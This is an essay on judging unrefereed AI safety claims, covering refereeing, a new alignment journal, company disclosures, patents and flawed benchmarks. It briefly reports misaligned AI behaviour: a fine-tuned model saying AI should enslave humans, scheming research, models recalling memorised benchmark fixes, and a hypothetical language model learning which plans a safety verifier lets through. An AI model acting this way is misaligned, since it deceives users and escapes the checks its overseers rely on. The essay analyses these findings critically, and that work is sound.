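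Commissioned reviews are still rare. The Unjournal organises and pays for public evaluations of research outside the journal system, and publishes them with ratings and the authors' responses. Its main fields are economics, policy and other social sciences. In April 2026, according to its *Team Discussion* (2026), the team was still considering whether to take on technical AI safety and whether to evaluate a widely discussed post by Toby Ord. The post drew conclusions about the limits of AI training from redacted charts.

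### The dispute over refereeing

People who avoid refereeing usually mention speed first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years reasons that there is no time to stand around writing.

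One well-known finding illustrates what readers can miss by waiting for refereed publication. On 24 February 2025, Betley and colleagues posted a preprint called *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. By June, other groups, including one at OpenAI, had produced the effect in other models and begun to explain it. The paper appeared at ICML in July, and *Nature* published a version on 14 January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint.

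Anyone who waited for the paper to appear in *Nature* would have missed most of a year's research. Submitting it had no downside, because the result was already public. By the summer, other people had reproduced the effect, which was better evidence than an acceptance. Speed is a good reason to post a paper before review, but it doesn't explain why so much work is never submitted for review.

The complaint about who the referees are is more serious. The Alignment Journal's editors argue that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability and rely on a narrow pool of rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. They add that traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature or the problems behind it. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), a mainstream venue, partly supported this complaint when it dropped its single annual deadline in October.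 It said that conferences that assign all their reviewers at once end up choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise.

Referees can also reject a paper's premise. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A paper on controlling a superintelligent system would have been hard to get past such a referee, however good its argument.

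The best reply is that the supply of referees depends on who submits. A commenter on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* pointed out that conferences had begun listing safety as a topic, and that researchers whose safety papers were accepted would review the next batch. He conceded that work like *Logical Induction* was still very hard to get accepted and that researchers felt some pressure to write more conventional papers, but he thought this was an acceptable drawback.

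Krueger and Saphra also appear on the other side of the dispute, whose complaint is that safety researchers are insular. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, one of which was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Such a group can go a long time without learning that somebody else has solved its problem. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing have this complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. They say the newcomers reinvent existing methods.

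Errors of interpretation can survive in the same way. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system pursues hidden goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. The paper treats the risk as serious, but notes that most of the alarming papers come from a small, overlapping set of writers who already believed that such systems were coming soon. People who share an expectation tend to read too much into the same evidence, and in this field they may also work together, live together and have the same funder.

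Defenders of the forums can answer that refereeing doesn't cure insularity. Even at a good conference, a second committee would reject about half of what the first accepted, and referees drawn from the same small community would share its blind spots. Open discussion at least lets anyone read the objections. That is a fair defence of the best threads, but it does little for outsiders, who can't tell whether the people arguing are specialists, or whether an unanswered objection was fatal or silly. Someone deciding whether to fund a safety design is usually an outsider, and for them the complaint about insularity matters more than the one about speed.

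### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to keep the speed and add the missing signal. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, published their plans in April 2026. They proposed to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 a paper, and gave a possible scale: $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, $100 for every week before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn

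2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + 2 × 100 + 300 = $1,500.

This seems inexpensive compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that the editors estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. They admit that payment could cause quarrels and look odd to other academics. Some government researchers can't take the money.

The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", may prove the more useful idea. A referee writes it for people deciding whether to read the paper, and it appears beside the authors' abstract. If the authors can't accept it and can't get it changed, they may withdraw the paper. The editors tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference. One paper, *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, says in its abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The referee, Rif A. Saurous, explains that nothing in the model learns, that it leaves out how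 training proceeds, and that the paper doesn't say why the jump happens. A reader with no mathematics can understand these caveats, but wouldn't have learned of them from the word "accepted" alone.

The Alignment Journal set out its criteria in September. Correctness means the claims are "worthy of belief" and serious caveats are as prominent as they deserve to be, in the abstract if necessary. Insight means the paper improves people's principled understanding of intelligent systems; a better benchmark score is not enough. Value means the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

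The journal is also meant for claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". That phrase is a good test for any safety proposal. "The gated planner's verifier makes harmful plans very unlikely to get through" is too vague to refute. A precise version would be that, for each plan, the probability that it is harmful and the verifier passes it is at most *ε*. The probability that at least one harmful plan gets through among *n* plans is then at most *nε*. With *ε* at one in a million and 10,000 plans, that is 1%. A critic can then accept the arithmetic but ask why *ε* should stay so low once the language model has learned which plans the verifier tends to pass.

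Many proposals would get no review at the journal, because it turns away attack-and-defence results that don't engage with theory, new training techniques supported mainly by their performance, and essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. It also requires a preprint of every submission, but makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. These exceptions should help authors whose papers arXiv's rule excludes.

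MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. That day, its website listed four papers under review, and the journal had filled three of the nine places for reviewers. One of the four papers examines the limitations of more than twenty methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, including "provably safe AI". The journal announces papers when review begins, so outsiders will be able to see which ones are never published, information that most venues do not disclose.

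It is too early to know whether paid referees will catch more mistakes. The journal is also still partly open to the charge of insularity, because its money comes mostly from funds devoted to AI safety and several of its editors and advisers are prominent in the field. Others are professors of computer science, engineering or neuroscience, and the journal plans to recruit referees from neighbouring disciplines. An acceptance with a signed, critical summary from one of these referees would be much stronger evidence than an acceptance alone.

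### Safety claims in company reports

Company safety reports are the hardest unrefereed work to check, because the company has the model, the test and the results, and decides what to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how things would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company. If they are accurate, a favorable result from that company is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, than the same result from a laboratory that publishes whatever it finds.

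An unrefereed report is easier to believe when a company is admitting a fault in its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in its own models, which it had little motive to invent, along with a framework for releasing such reports sooner. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company called its earlier disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. The six cases don't show how often its models misbehave, as OpenAI itself warned.

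*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has an "evidential inversion", in which the more a claim matters, the less of its evidence outsiders get to see. An ordinary paper on recognising images comes with code and a fixed set of test images, so anyone can rerun it. But a statement that outside testers found that a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons may come as a single paragraph, without the test procedure or the threshold for "dangerous".

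Vishwarupe and colleagues locate the problem in the step from description to judgement. Moving from "The model refuses 94% of these harmful prompts" to "The model is safe enough to release" requires a reason why 94% is enough and why these were the right prompts. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, which they chose because the disclosure was about as cooperative as any at present. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that bore on safety.

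The general pattern is less well supported than the example. Their ranking of claims from "high" to "near zero" reproducibility is largely their own judgement. They support it with a transparency index on which the industry averaged 40 out of 100, but that index measures how open companies are, not whether anyone can rerun a particular test. The inversion is plausible and easy to illustrate, but nobody seems to have measured it across a large sample of claims.

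Their remedy is to make authors list every safety claim in a paper, state exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
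| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same material to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary for everyone else | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never "safe enough to release" |

The paper illustrates the tiers with an invented model. The public claim is that the model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in an open test set, up from 71%. The controlled claim is that it stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, which a panel could inspect. The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. This last claim may be included as context, but not as an argument for release.

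Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. They reply to the worry that some tests are too dangerous to publish by pointing to medical ethics boards and security researchers, who already review sensitive material in confidence. They respond to the fear that strict rules would drive companies away by saying they think a company's inability to satisfy even a confidential panel is information about its claim. Some critics say that reproducing a laboratory test proves little about a deployed system. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that uncertainty remains, and want authors to state it so that others can trace it. They also propose unaffiliated members, fixed terms, access logs and a five-year ban on reviewing former collaborators, because panels might leak or fall under the companies' influence.

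Vishwarupe and colleagues are less convincing on the critics' remaining objection, that AI companies don't need NeurIPS because they can publish on their own websites and governments will read it there. They reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review and submit their most significant technical work. That may be true of methods, but the claim that a particular model is safe to release usually appears in the company's own report, as it did with Mythos Preview, and a conference rule would not apply to that report. Even for papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with at most five confidential reviews a year.

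A reader can apply the tiers before a conference such as NeurIPS has reviewed the work. If the people proposing a safe design say it did well in a test that no outsider has seen, that result belongs in the bottom tier, whatever their reasons for secrecy.

### Reading an unrefereed proposal

The first thing to look for is named critics. "Leading experts have reviewed this design" is weak evidence if nobody can ask those experts what they thought. If they are named, the reader can find out whether they know the subject, whether they work for or share a funder with the proposer, and whether they would repeat their praise in public. Criticism from one hostile specialist who has read the whole document is often more useful than a page of endorsements.

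The reader can also check how the authors responded to criticism. A good response addresses the strongest form of the objection and either shows where it fails or narrows the claim. With the gated planner, somebody will ask who defines "harm", and replying that the verifier is mathematically rigorous doesn't answer that question. If a proposal has had no public discussion, the reader can ask the authors for the best objection they have heard, since most people who have shown serious work to serious critics can name one immediately.

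Corrections count in an author's favour, up to a point. A dated note that withdraws a claim or repairs a proof shows that somebody found the mistake and the authors acted on it. Preprint servers usually keep earlier versions, so a reader can compare them and see whether a result promised in one version was moved to future work in a later one without acknowledgement.

Released materials are the best substitute for refereeing, because outsiders can use them to check the work without trusting anyone. For an unbuilt design, these might be the full proof, the specification and a list of the assumptions. The release for the gated planner could also include the verifier and the 3,000 simulated plans. Others could then rerun the test, see what sorts of plan it left out, and try some of those.

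## Patents

Unlike a forum post, a granted patent has been examined by a government official, often for two or three years, who could have refused it. The gated planner has a granted patent, but how much this should reassure anyone depends on what the examiner had to decide.

### What the examiner decides

In the United States, an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compares the application with earlier patents and publications, and asks four main questions:

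- Is the invention new, or had somebody already made it public?
- Would it have been obvious to a person skilled in the field?
- Is it useful?
- Does the application describe it well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it?

The examiner examines the patent's "claims", the numbered sentences that define exactly what the patent covers. Claims don't have to include anything about how well the invention performs.

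A patent requires novelty and non-obviousness, but neither is evidence that a design is safe. If anything, novelty is a reason for caution, because a design that nobody else had published has no track record.

Patents require an invention to be useful, but the standard is low. The USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* requires examiners to accept an applicant's factual statements about what the invention is good for, unless the examiners have evidence that would make someone skilled in the field doubt them. Partial success is enough, and courts have said that an invention fails only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result". The few that have failed include a perpetual motion machine, a cold fusion process and a device for changing the taste of food with a magnet.

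An applicant also needs only one credible use. Other statements about usefulness can be incredible without defeating the application, and examiners should not make the applicant delete inessential ones, however inaccurate. The gated planner could therefore pass because it can schedule deliveries, and its patent could still include an untested statement that it would keep a superintelligent system under control.

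The manual says applicants do not have to show that an invention is "completely safe". It cites a court's view that full testing of a prosthetic device for safety and effectiveness is a job for the Food and Drug Administration. That division of labour is sensible for medical devices, but no American agency approves AI systems in general before they go on sale, so there may be nobody to do such testing for the gated planner.

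### A description in place of a machine

A patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. The USPTO's *2164 The Enablement Requirement* explains that the test is whether the reader could do so without "undue experimentation". Examiners weigh at least eight factors, including how broad the patent claims are, how predictable the field is, how much guidance the inventor gives and whether there are any working examples.

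An inventor can patent an invention without building it, because the law treats filing a sufficient description as a substitute. Lawyers call this "constructive reduction to practice". An examiner should never reject an application as not enabled solely because it lacks evidence that the invention works. The applicant has to persuade the examiner that the description is more likely than not adequate only after the examiner has given reasons for doubting it.

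There is a good argument for not requiring a finished machine before granting a patent. When Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, a kind of laser, nobody had yet built one that worked as he described. In 1987 an appeal court held that this was not enough on its own to refuse him. Gas lasers did turn out to work, so requiring a finished machine would have penalised an inventor who was right early.

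Enablement comes closest to testing safety when the applicant writes safety into a patent claim. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had claimed every antibody that performed a certain function, potentially millions, but had identified only 26 by their structure. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid because "the more one claims, the more one must enable". A claim to "a verifier that blocks every harmful plan" might fail for the same reason. A careful lawyer would instead claim a verifier that compares a plan's predicted effects with a stored list of forbidden ones and blocks the plan if any match. A competent programmer could build that verifier, but it could still be dangerous if the list were wrong.

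Section 114 of the patent statute allows the USPTO to demand a working model, but according to its *608 Disclosure*, examiners do not ordinarily require one to show that a device works, except in cases of perpetual motion. An applicant whose device is questioned may choose how to prove that it works. Guidance from IPONZ, New Zealand's patent office, describes the case of Newman, an American who applied in 1979 for a patent on what the USPTO regarded as a perpetual motion machine. The USPTO rejected the application, and Newman went to court. The judge, rather than the USPTO, ordered a test by the National Bureau of Standards, which found that the machine put out no more power than it took in.

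Examiners at the European Patent Office look at performance a little more closely. They judge obviousness partly by asking what technical problem the invention solves compared with the closest earlier work. If an applicant relies on an advantage, such as fewer errors, the examiner will disregard it unless the applicant makes it credible. Examiners still work from documents, however. *Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) points out that many jurisdictions grant patents on inventions that nobody has yet shown to work.

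### Experiments that nobody performed

Some patents report experiments that never took place. In these "prophetic examples", the applicant describes a procedure and the result they expect, sometimes with specific numbers. A "working example" describes something the applicant actually did. Janet Freilich, a law professor, made the first empirical analysis of the practice in *Prophetic Patents* (2019). She observes that people in most other settings would regard invented data as fraud, but patent law treats prophetic examples as almost equivalent to real results.

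Patent applicants may describe predictions in the present or future tense, but not in the past, so readers are supposed to tell predictions from results by the tense of the verb. "The verifier blocks 98% of harmful plans" may be a forecast, whereas "the verifier blocked 98% of harmful plans" should mean that someone measured it. Discover's *Scientists Are Citing Patents for Things That Don't Actually Exist* gives the example of a 1969 patent for a magnetically levitating train, in which the system "generates" a force that floats the train above the ground. The first commercial one ran about a decade later.

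Verb tense is a poor guide to whether the work described in a patent was done. Applicants use the present tense for machines that exist as well as for predicted results. The past tense is better evidence, but not proof. In *Apotex v. UCB* (2014), an inventor admitted that he had never performed experiments he had described entirely in the past tense. Courts can punish this, but few examiners will discover it. According to Snell & Wilmer's *USPTO Update*, a law firm's note on the office's 2021 guidance, the USPTO does not normally question the results in an application, whether they are predicted or real.

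Freilich and Lisa Ouellette, who teaches law at Stanford, checked whether people who cite patents distinguish predicted results from actual ones. They randomly selected 100 patents that later writers had cited for predicted results. In 99 cases, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Fictitious’ patents misleading scientists, researchers warn*, the citation did not make clear that the results were predictions. Some of the writers may have known this and thought it not worth mentioning, but their readers could not tell from the citation. The sample is small, but the result is so lopsided that a larger one would hardly change the conclusion.

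Freilich and Ouellette want patents to label predictions plainly. They also interviewed people who draft patents to find out whether a less confusing format would lose any benefit of prophetic examples. *Lawyers suggest better labeling on prophetic patent applications* (2019) describes a further problem that labels would not solve. Typically nobody updates a patent once researchers have learned whether the technique works, so a prediction that failed years ago can still look like a result.

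### The Navy's craft

On 28 April 2016, the US Navy applied for a patent on a vehicle invented by one of its engineers, Salvatore Pais. The granted version, *Craft using an inertial mass reduction device* (2018), describes a cavity between two walls, the outer one electrically charged. Microwaves make the cavity vibrate, which is supposed to create a "local polarized vacuum" around the craft and reduce its inertial mass (its resistance to acceleration). The craft could then move at extraordinary speed through air, water and space. *A Hybrid Craft using an Inertial Mass Modification Device* (Pais, 2017), a paper for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, opens with "It is possible to envision" and presents much the same idea.

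The patent examiner had doubts. According to *Docs Show Navy Got 'UFO' Patent Granted*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, the chief technical officer of the Naval Aviation Enterprise then intervened, and the Navy warned of Chinese advances in similar technology. Those advances may be a reason to want the patent, but they are hardly evidence that the craft would fly. Still, under the manual, examiners should accept a qualified expert's opinion if it rests on relevant, undisputed facts, which may have made a senior official's support hard to dismiss. The USPTO granted the patent on 4 December 2018.

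Meanwhile, the Navy was testing the "Pais Effect", the proposed way of generating extremely strong electromagnetic fields on which the patents rest. The War Zone's *The Navy Finally Speaks Up About Its Bizarre “UFO Patent” Experiments* reports, citing a Navy spokesman, that the tests ran from October 2016 to September 2019 and cost $508,000, of which $462,000 went on salaries. The spokesman said the effect "could not be proven" and no further research followed. The Daily Beast's *Did the Navy Try to Design Its Own UFO?* reports the same dates, cost and result from the same spokesman.

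The tests therefore began about five months after the Navy filed its application and ended nine months after the grant. The examiner allowed the patent while the Navy was still testing whether the central effect existed. Three years of tests produced no positive result, as one would expect if the effect had no scientific basis, which was the view of every physicist The War Zone had spoken to. The tests did not disprove the effect, however, and they covered a field generator, not a craft. In November 2019 Pais still wrote that his work would "be proven correct one fine day".

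This case shows that an invention can have a patent, a conference paper and a large institution's support, and still fail to produce its basic effect when its owner tests it. People remember the patent because it is so odd, so it isn't evidence of how often patents cover things that don't work.

### Applications and grants

Patent databases list the same craft a second time, as *Craft Using an Inertial Mass Reduction Device* (2017). This is the application, published on 2 November 2017, thirteen months before the patent was granted, and its abstract is nearly identical to the patent's. The USPTO publishes most applications about 18 months after filing, whatever their merits. Publication and the phrase "patent pending" show only that someone filed an application.

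The number on a patent document usually shows whether it is an application or a granted patent. American published applications have numbers that begin with the year, such as 2017/0313446, and a code beginning with A. Granted patents have a plain serial number, such as 10,144,532, and a code beginning with B. It is better to read the granted version, because examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before allowing them.

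The correspondence between examiner and applicant is normally public too, once the application has been published. Reporters for The War Zone found Navy documents about one of Pais's patents while searching the USPTO's database (*Navy’s Advanced Aerospace Tech Boss Claims Key ‘UFO’ Patent Is Operable*). Like a conference's published reviews, the file can be more informative than the decision, because it contains the examiner's objections and the applicant's answers.

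### What the gated planner's patent is worth

The patent shows that its inventors had described a particular design by a certain date. They could not add new matter to the description after filing, so if they now promote a different verifier, anyone can compare it with the one in the patent. The description may be detailed enough to build from. It can include program code, although a listing of more than 300 lines goes into an appendix that the patent office does not print with the patent.

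The grant is also slight evidence that the design is coherent, because an examiner might notice an incoherent description. Suppose that 60% of coherent designs would get a patent, and 45% of incoherent ones. The likelihood ratio for coherence is then 0.60 / 0.45 = 1.33, which raises a 50% chance to 57%. On the earlier guess that one coherent design in ten would stay safe in a far more capable system, the probability of lasting safety rises from 5% to 5.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. The ratio would be even closer to 1 for a claim that depends less on the quality of the description, such as safety in tests that the examiner never saw.

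One could argue that the act of filing deserves more weight as evidence. The applicants spent thousands of dollars, mostly on lawyers, and exposed their design to critics, and a bluffer would have had reasons to avoid both.

The cost of filing helps to separate serious proposers from idle ones, but it does much less to separate safe designs from unsafe ones, because people with an unsafe design usually believe in it just as firmly. The filing may also pay for itself whether or not the design works, because early patents may help small firms to raise money, as Freilich and Ouellette note. They add that patents granted too early may discourage other researchers from doing the work needed to make an idea succeed. For an unbuilt safety design, that work would include the missing tests.

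Disclosure is the stronger half of the argument, but it helps only if a competent critic reads the document, and a preprint of the same text would help as much. Patents also leave things out, because applicants need not explain what specialists already know, and describing one way of making the invention can be enough.

The definition of harm is the most useful thing to look up in the gated planner's patent. The examiner may have accepted a diagram with a box labelled "harm criteria" and no definition, even though defining harm is the hardest part of the design.

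## Experimental results

A patent can contain results that nobody obtained. An experiment is usually better evidence than a credential, because it requires something to run and the results can go against the person running it. The gated planner has been tested in one experiment, which ran the verifier on 3,000 simulated plans and found no errors.

A reader can put six questions to a result like this, in the following order:

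1. What did the experimenters measure? Here it was the number of plans that the verifier misjudged, by the authors' own definition of harm.
2. Against which baseline? There was none.
3. On which cases? Simulated plans, none of which came from the language model that would write the real ones.
4. With how many runs? One pass through 3,000 plans.
5. Who ran it? The authors, who also hold the patent.
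6. Can others repeat it? Only if the authors release the verifier and the plans.

Asking the questions in this order saves time because a bad answer to an early question can make the rest irrelevant. For example, if a test measures the wrong property, repeating it only makes that measurement more precise.

### Does the test measure the property?

Researchers cannot measure "safety" or "reasoning" directly, so they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and treat the score as a stand-in. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property its makers say it measures.

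For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the property being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

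These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, 16% would still be low after correcting for any plausible coding error. The review stops at 2024.

A test can lack validity even when nobody was careless, as one of their examples shows. AIME is an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, where these models struggle.

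Psychologists check a test's validity partly by comparing it with other tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their method to AI. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rank models in a similar order. Discriminant validity means that those two tests agree with each other more than with tests of something else. A safety score should pass both checks, and the discriminant check has been harder to pass.

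*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% measure safety only as a pass or fail rate, ignoring how bad each failure was. The review also points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. For the gated planner, severity makes no difference as long as the verifier has made no errors. If it had made three, the first thing to check would be whether they involved late parcels or deaths.

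### Two coding benchmarks that failed an audit

A well-known and carefully made benchmark can still be broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem, because many problems in the original version were faulty.

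In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail.

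The auditors picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If models couldn't solve any of those honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of the original problem descriptions or fixes, which must have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought nearly impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task description didn't require but that the software's later release notes described.

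OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged 27.4%, while human engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI has a stake in these findings because it sells models that the benchmarks rank, but a separate audit of the full set, included in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of cases unsolvable.

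The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. A few of those passes may be deserved, but others may reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements, or memorized solutions.

Readers of a safety proposal seldom have six engineers available, but they can ask for ten test cases with the expected answers and work through them by hand. This takes an afternoon and will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects a third of the cases.

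### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They combined the results of twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to look less safe.

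| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −67% |

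The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS behaves like one more capability test. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher ETHICS score and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, but others have weak or negative correlations, so the study doesn't show that safety benchmarks as a whole mostly measure capability. They tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave often don't. A property that correlates strongly with capability can still be important, since a model that avoids misconceptions is better than one that spreads them. The difficulty is deciding whether to credit a better score to the safety method or to an increase in general capability.

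Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found almost no relation between safety and a common measure of general ability (a correlation of about 0.10). *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on long plans and found that the more capable ones were generally safer, though this excludes runs the agent failed to finish.

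*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. Three benchmarks covered enough models to compare, and they ranked the same 18 models in different orders. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, and the worst score for recognising harmless behaviour on another benchmark, R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of each harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails also looks safe.

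R-Judge has a stranger fault. A model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

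F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models did worse than that. The gated planner's verifier could achieve something similar by blocking every plan. No harmful plan would get through, but the system would be useless, so a reader should also look for the share of harmless plans that the verifier allowed.

These studies disagree partly because they test different behaviour in different models, and they don't establish a general law about safety and capability. A proposer can avoid most of this difficulty by testing the same model with and without the safety method, because any difference then can't come from a more capable model.

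### Ablation and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A design usually combines several changes, and its authors tend to credit the most interesting one. Experimenters can check this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part, leave everything else unchanged, and run the test again. If the score hardly changes, that part did not produce it.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is an instructive case because outsiders did the ablation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with only 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its design, based on ideas about the brain, has two linked modules that work at different speeds. The fast module takes several steps of detailed computation while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast one's result, and the fast module starts again from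 the updated context.

The developers trained HRM on about 1,000 examples and reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They reported scores of 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7, both far larger models. They attributed HRM's success to the extra computational depth provided by its two-speed design.

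ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the original claim, which ARC Prize rounds to 41%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

The fall from 40.3% on the public puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones is weaker evidence of overfitting than it may seem. The two sets are not matched for difficulty, and ARC Prize says that a model merely overfitted to the public puzzles might have dropped to 10% or less. Chance also affects a score based on only 100 tasks. The standard error of a 32% score is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100), or about 4.7 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 23% to 41%. ARC Prize called the result impressive for such a small model.

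The evidence for HRM's score is much stronger than the evidence for the explanation of that score. ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the standard network behind today's chatbots, and left the rest of HRM's training process unchanged. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it. HRM also used more computation, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

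Most of the gain came from an outer loop around HRM's two modules, which ARC Prize describes as under-documented. The loop repeatedly feeds the model's answer back into it for refinement. One round of refinement added 13 points over none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training with refinement raised the score by more than 15 points, even when the model made only one pass at test time.

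ARC Prize also trained the model on only the 400 puzzles used in the evaluation, showing it their worked examples but not the test answers. It still scored 31%, so most of its ability was specific to those puzzles. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code, and this version cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. The phrase "general-purpose reasoning" in the original abstract overstates this ability.

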